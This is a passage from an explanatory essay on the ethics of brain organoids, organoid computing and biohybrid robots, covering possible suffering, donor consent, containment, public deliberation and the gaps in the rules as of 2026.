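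Comparing benefits and harms is more useful because it can give different answers for the same tissue. Researchers have used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a serious genetic disorder that affects the heart and the nervous system. They watched neurons fail to migrate properly, identified possible causes and found a drug that restored normal migration in the assembloids. The drug is now in safety tests on animals. Nobody could have watched the neurons migrate in a womb, so the research had no good alternative.

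Computing is harder to justify this way. An ordinary chip plays Doom much better than neurons do, and some participants at the Asilomar Conference suspected that organoid computing lacked a clear use. Its supporters answered that it could save energy and help model neurological disease. If a system might suffer, modeling disease seems a much stronger reason than saving energy, at least until someone shows that the energy savings are real.

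### A moratorium until 2050

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would stop much earlier. *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Metzinger's term for artificially created experience is *synthetic phenomenology*. He was writing mainly about machines, but an organoid connected to a computer raises much the same concern.

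On his account, a system suffers only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that experiences seem to belong to it.
3. Some of its states feel bad.
4. It can't recognise those states as internal representations, so it experiences them simply as how things are and can't distance itself from them.

Metzinger argues that we don't know how to rule these conditions out, and that technology could multiply any suffering very quickly. This is more worrying when the systems are identical. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a certain type of organoid suffers when it computes, and a company has 1,000 of them. If the organoids are alike, they probably all suffer or none does, so the company is accepting a small chance of 1,000 victims. The low expected number of victims, 0.1, shouldn't reassure it.

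The scope of a ban on "knowingly" risking consciousness is unclear. Under a strict reading, it could stop nearly all research on complex organoids, and it would block many of the experiments that could show which organoids are risky. If read leniently, it would stop nothing, because scientists could say they saw no evidence of consciousness.

A broad pause in the research would set patients back considerably. Patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference, including people concerned with severe autism, Rett syndrome and Alzheimer's disease, said they did not want the research to slow down, but they wanted enough oversight to prevent a scandal that could end it. A pause limited to commercial computing, or to experiments that give tissue a stake in its own survival, would affect patients much less. It would still do some harm, because experiments in which organoids learn could help explain disorders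 of learning.

### Donors and owners

Neurons grown from volunteers' cells are now sold commercially. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* reports that Cortical Labs sells the CL1 for more than $35,000 and rents access to its cultures for $2,100 a month. Even if these neurons feel nothing, it matters whether the volunteers agreed to have their cells used commercially.

Donors commonly give broad consent, which allows many kinds of research without listing them. Cells can stay in storage for years, so researchers may use them for a kind of research that didn't exist when the donor signed the form. Participants at the Asilomar meeting thought that someone who supports stem cell research might still object to brain organoids, to human neurons in a rat, or to a "human-machine hybrid". Some donors may also fear that an organoid could keep their memories. Researchers could easily explain on the consent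 form that this is scientifically implausible, since the organoid grows from a skin or blood cell.

The participants didn't agree on how specific consent should be. Asking about every possible use would exhaust donors and slow research. But it seems reasonable to ask separately about commercial computing, since it is far from what most people mean by medical research. This would be easy with new donors but much harder with existing cell lines, whose donors may be anonymous or dead.

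Donors are also unlikely to receive a share of the profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that John Moore did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a valuable cell line, although his physician should have told him of his own financial interest in them. Courts elsewhere may decide differently. In 2023, the family of Henrietta Lacks settled with the company Thermo Fisher over cells that doctors had taken from her without permission in 1951.

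Selling the cells also creates practical problems. Organoids and cultured neurons carry the donor's genome, which a buyer could in principle read. A donor who changes their mind can do little once the neurons are inside a machine on another continent. If a culture ever had interests, the donor's consent and the buyer's contract would both be irrelevant, because neither person can agree to suffering on its behalf.

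### Containment

Coghlan and Leins noted in 2020 that xenobots couldn't reproduce. A year later xenobots were piling loose cells into new xenobots, so this kind of reassurance can quickly go out of date. Even so, dependence on life support contains both xenobots and muscle-driven robots. A xenobot that escaped into a pond wouldn't find thousands of loose embryonic frog cells there, and it would fall apart when its yolk ran out. Muscle-driven robots would die even sooner in cold water without nutrients.

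The environmental risks that Coghlan and Leins describe come from future versions that are "more extensively autopoietic", live longer or reproduce. Building robots to meet the metabolism requirement therefore conflicts with containment as well as with welfare. A robot that could find its own food in open water would do much better on the questions about energy and behaviour, but would be much harder to recover.

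Mestre and colleagues imagine a robot that has muscle from an invertebrate, takes nutrients from the sea and breaks down microplastics. Its designers make sure that it stays near its release site and degrades after some time, but animals eat it anyway. Ecologists warn that species could die out and that microplastics could enter the human food chain. A consequentialist would compare this damage with the damage from leaving the plastic in the sea. Someone who thinks damaging the environment is wrong in itself would refuse to release the robots even if leaving the plastic would do more damage.

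Engineers could deliberately make a biohybrid robot depend on a laboratory to survive. In 2015, two teams modified bacteria to need an artificial amino acid, which a laboratory has to supply, in order to survive. A biohybrid robot with the same need would be safer because it would be less able to sustain itself.

Coghlan and Leins also mention deliberate misuse, including biological robots that carry harmful agents for warfare or assassination, and people building them at home. Such misuse seems unlikely with xenobots, because they are millimetre-sized pieces of frog tissue that a laboratory has to keep at 14 °C, and easier weapons are available.

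### Who should decide?

Researchers who build biohybrid robots have written very little about ethics. Mestre and colleagues searched a database in May 2023 and found 1,648 publications about biohybrid devices. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant. Other papers may discuss ethics in the main text.

Mestre and colleagues apply four ethical theories to their imagined cases to produce questions for researchers, and don't try to decide which theory is right. They expect people to go on disagreeing, and for that reason they want members of the public to deliberate alongside experts from an early stage. They propose several practical steps:

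- Laboratories would train students in responsible research and add ethics statements to their papers.
- Universities would adapt their review boards to cover this kind of work.
- Conferences would require ethics statements, and countries would develop an international framework together.

Ethics statements prompt people to think briefly about the issues, but they don't restrict what anyone does. Mestre and colleagues also mention mandatory impact assessments and guidelines for treating potentially sentient robots humanely, which would be more effective. They worry that too much bureaucracy would hold back useful research, but also that if scientists do nothing, a moral panic could lead to much cruder rules.

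A public panel can decide how much risk of causing an organoid pain is acceptable for a new drug or for a computer game, even though it can't find out whether the organoid feels pain. Scientists have no special authority on what risk is acceptable. So far there has been little public deliberation of this kind. As of 2026, nobody had carried out public engagement on neural organoids in the UK, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. An American study by the sociologist John Evans found that some people thought a metaphysical "connection" remained between donors and organoids grown from their cells. Wording also affected people's answers, as they were less supportive of putting human organoids into animals when the description called the animals "humanised".

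In *A Meat-Summer Night's Dream*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) staged a dinner set in a fictional Paris restaurant in 2052, where six people from creative industries pretended to eat a biohybrid flying robot. The story's robots were unconscious by design, because they had a computer in place of a brain, but the diners still raised the question of sentience. Six diners can't represent the public, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do. Even so, engineers who try to reassure people by saying that a living robot is "designed not to feel" will probably still face questions about sentience.

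### The rules in 2026

The most influential rules for organoids are guidelines, not laws. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes them, and many funders and journals expect scientists to follow them. The current version, *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025), sorts experiments by how much review they need. The August 2025 revision concerned models of early embryos grown from stem cells. It expanded oversight of these models and prohibited using them for ectogenesis (development outside the womb), according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*.

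For brain organoids, by contrast, the guidelines only require scientists to report work done in a dish. The work doesn't need a specialised review, however complex the organoids are. The Asilomar Conference report notes that the society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and that the 2021 revision didn't fully deal with assembloids.

Animal-research law generally protects whole animals. The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers living vertebrates other than humans, and octopuses and their relatives. It protects a rat that receives a human organoid, but not an organoid in a dish. The Act covers frogs only once they can feed independently, so it wouldn't cover the early embryos that supply cells for xenobots. European Union law has a similar threshold for larvae. An enactivist might approve of this threshold, although it isn't a theory of mind.

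Human tissue law leaves a gap as well, since Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material created from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council thinks that extending the Act to organoids now would be premature, because they aren't similar enough to brains, but wants the government to keep the question under review. In the meantime, it recommends shared guidance, better records and a review of consent procedures. It also wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas requests for uses that wouldn't meet British legal or ethical standards.

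Companies leave much of the responsibility to their users. FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for access to its organoids, gives selected research groups free access, and doesn't require users to disclose what they plan to do. A university scientist who rents a culture may have to answer to a review board, but a private customer may not. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs has written about the ethics with academic bioethicists. Both companies advertise their prices for access to living neurons, but it is much harder to find out what the donors agreed to.

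In November 2025, a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called in the journal *Science* for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". The Asilomar meeting took place the same month. Its report, published in September 2026, recommends two to three years of work on draft guidelines, together with a system for monitoring research. One working group complained that nobody knows how much organoid research there is.

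The participants didn't settle whether a new organisation should do this, who would pay for it or whom it would answer to. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules and suggested that journals and funders could encourage compliance. That could work well for universities, but it would have much less influence on a company that sells computers, which can do business without publishing papers or applying for grants.

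These efforts also cover only some living machines. The Asilomar report is about human neural organoids, which it defines as three-dimensional and self-organising, so a strict reading excludes the flat cultures in a CL1. The report also leaves out xenobots, muscle-driven robots and rat neurons. The Nuffield Council discusses the CL1, but its recommendations are about the UK.

Both reports suggest features that could trigger a closer review, such as size, complexity, signs of internal representation or a connection to a computer. Neither list includes making the tissue's survival depend on its own activity. Under the metabolism requirement, that is one of the most important changes an engineer could make. A FinalSpark user could already make an organoid's food depend on its performance without telling anyone.
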